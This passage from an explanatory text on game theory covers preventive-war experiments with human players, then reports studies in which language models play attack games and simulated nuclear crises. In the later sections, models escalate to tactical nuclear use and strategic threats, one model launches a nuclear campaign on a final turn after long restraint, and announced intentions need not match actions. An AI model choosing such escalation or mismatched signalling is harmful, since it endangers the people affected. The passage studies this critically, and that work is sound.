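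The declining player wins a fight with probability 0.8 in the first stage but only 0.3 in the second. It expects 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens from fighting in the first stage. The rising player can offer at most 10 in that stage, and has no reason to offer anything in the second because fighting would then be worth only 1 token to the declining player. The declining player should therefore always fight in the first stage. If its first-stage chance of winning is 0.7, fighting is worth only 9 tokens and an offer of 9 should prevent a fight.

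The table gives the results for all seven versions. Except where noted, they use the basic rules.

| Version | Value of fighting at once | Prediction | Participants | Fought at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11 | War | 80 | 57% |
| Smaller loss of power | 9 | Peace | 80 | 41% |
| Rising player must keep its promise | 11 | Peace | 70 | 44% |
| Players can chat first | 11 | War | 80 | 29% |
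| Same partner and role in all rounds | 11 | War | 80 | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 7 | Peace | 40 | 27% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 15 | War | 40 | 72% |

A smaller loss of power, a binding promise and a higher cost of war all made fighting less common, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that reducing the chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7 would cut the frequency of war from 100% to zero, but it fell by only 16 percentage points.

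Caution explains part of the gap. In the basic version, a declining player who has received an offer of 10 can accept it or fight, with an 80% chance of gaining 15 and a 20% chance of losing 5. Fighting is worth 11 on average, but a cautious player may prefer a certain 10, which is also half of everything available. Slightly fewer than half of the players who received this offer fought.

Caution can't explain why players fought when the theory predicted peace. In the version with a smaller loss of power, a quarter of those offered 10 tokens rejected them for a gamble worth 9. Abbink and colleagues suggest that some players may give up tokens to fight because they want a fair division or want to teach the other player a lesson. If so, the prediction was based on the wrong payoffs, since it counted only tokens.

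Being able to make a binding promise helped less than it should have, partly because the promises were often too small. The declining player needed a total of at least 11 tokens, and the rising player offered less in 42% of cases. About 60% of these smaller offers led to war, compared with 32% of the larger ones.

Two minutes of chat before each round halved the frequency of war, although in theory non-binding talk should have no effect in this game. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10, only 8% of declining players fought.

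### Small stakes and no real danger

In the 2017 preemptive strike game, a player started with about US$9. Participants in the arms race experiment earned about US$24 on average, and those in the preventive war experiment about US$10. The players were students who chose anonymously, and a "destroyed" player suffered no physical harm.

Small stakes could make attacks more common, because people feel far less guilty about taking a few hundred yen from a stranger than about killing, especially when the instructions avoid words such as "attack", as those in the 2017 experiment did. Small stakes could also make attacks less common, because people are less afraid than they would be in real danger. The attack rate was higher in 2013, when victims lost two thirds of their money, than in 2017, when they lost half, but no single experiment has compared the two amounts.

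Governments also have more time to decide than players in the original game, where almost everyone who attacked pressed the button within a second of the start. A government can spend days consulting advisers and gathering intelligence, which may calm its leaders or give them more reasons to be afraid.

The attack rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often states would attack. Comparisons between versions of the same experiment are more informative, because the stakes were equally small in each. Removing the other player's button, hiding the rockets or allowing trade changed the attack rates substantially, and small stakes alone can't explain that.

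### Language models with stated payoffs

Researchers have also run attack games with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) gave the models a prompt that ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma but included no numerical payoffs.

Copies of the same model chose simultaneously in each round, and any attack ended the game. Games without an attack stopped after ten rounds, but the prompt included this limit in only one version. Each of four models played 20 games of each version, for 320 games in all. The table gives the percentage of games with an attack.

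| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 95 | 90 | 75 | 0 | 65 |
| Three players, unknown length | 100 | 100 | 95 | 30 | 81 |
| Two players, known to last ten rounds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two players, unknown length, with messages | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 43 |

The prompt ranks the outcomes of one round but gives no rule for adding up payoffs over several, and the equilibria depend on that rule. If each peaceful round adds to a player's total, peace and immediate mutual attack can both be equilibria when the number of rounds is unknown, so the theory does not predict a particular attack rate.

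When both players know there are ten rounds, both should attack in the tenth at the latest. They need not attack earlier if payoffs accumulate. With the running example's prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a player who attacks alone in the ninth round gets 0.64 and ends the game, while a player who waits gets 0.50 and then 0.40. But if only the final outcome counts, waiting yields 0.40, so reasoning backwards leads to an attack in the first round.

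All 80 games of known length ended in war, as both readings predict. The attack came in the first round in 60 games and in the last round in only one. In one game, Gemini's written reasoning worked back from the tenth round to the conclusion that attacking at once was the unique subgame-perfect strategy. That conclusion is correct only if payoffs don't accumulate. Chupilkin warns that such explanations are text generated under instructions and may not reveal how a model reached its choice.

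Identical copies did not always make the same choice. In 25 of the 80 games in the basic version, one copy attacked while the other held, although their prompts differed only in whether they were Agent A or Agent B. The copies matched in the other 55 games, or 69%. With the running example's payoffs, they would have to match 83% of the time for Hofstadter's argument for holding to work.

When a third player was added, the share of individual players who attacked rose from 49% to 62%. Some increase in war would be expected even without this rise, because one more player could attack.

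Allowing messages reduced the number of games in which both players attacked from 27 to 7, but the number with a lone attacker rose slightly, from 25 to 27. Most of the change came in the first round, where the number of games with an attack fell from 51 to 33. The models couldn't read each other's messages until the second round, so they must have been responding to the prompt's description of the message channel.

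### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The seven scenarios included a struggle over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 verbally described actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the affected side knew.

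Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the games, which means they used alerts, posturing and demonstrations without using nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes target the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out strategic war |
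|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The samples are small. Each model played one side in 12 games and both sides in one, so 7% is one case out of 14. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents twice turned its lesser nuclear actions into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it used tactical weapons 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

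In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the last one. An accident turned the campaign into all-out war. GPT-5.2's opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack. Gemini had no turn left to retaliate, as in the last round of a repeated game.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. The opponent reduced its level of escalation after only 25% of the 268 nuclear actions, which included signals. The models never used any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when they were losing.

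### What the nuclear simulations can and can't test

Payne compares the models' behaviour with ideas from Schelling and other strategists rather than with a calculated equilibrium. To calculate one, an analyst would have to add payoffs. A game ended when one side knocked out the other, and if neither did, the final balance between them decided the result. These rules make winning better than losing, but they don't establish whether a victory after a nuclear exchange is better than a peaceful defeat.

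Whether GPT-5.2's late attacks were mistakes depends on the payoffs. If only winning counts, a player about to lose at the deadline should try anything that might change the result. If the payoffs include millions of deaths, the same attack may be the worst choice available. The game is finite, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium once someone assigns payoffs.

The design also makes it hard to tell what caused the escalation. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the story. The prompts gave the leaders personalities and described one as unpredictable, so Gemini's statement that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool" partly reflected the prompt. A further test could run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and with a neutral description of the leader.

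The models were also playing a game in which nobody could die, and they may have treated it as fiction. The lack of real danger doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because the players in Schelling's war games of 1961 faced none either and still did not use nuclear weapons. A fair comparison would need people to play Payne's game under the same rules for winning.

Payne cites a 2024 wargame by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the scenario was worded.

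The two studies from 2026 rank the developers' models by aggression in nearly opposite order. In Chupilkin's basic game, Claude Sonnet never attacked and GPT-5 attacked most often. In Payne's simulations, Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons most often, while GPT-5.2 rarely used them without a deadline. The studies tested different versions, but the contrast is still a reason not to treat aggression in one game as a fixed trait of a model. Developers have since released more capable models, and these results are a poor guide to how those would play.

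A test of whether newer models follow equilibrium reasoning should vary the payoffs enough to change the equilibrium. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives payoffs for 38 games, including three prisoner's dilemmas. The payoff for mutual cooperation is 3 in all three, while the payoff for defecting alone is 5, 6 or 7, depending on the game. Lowering the payoff for defecting alone to 2 would turn the game into an assurance game. A model that responds to the equilibrium, and not just to the size of the reward, should change its play mainly when the payoff for defecting alone crosses 3.
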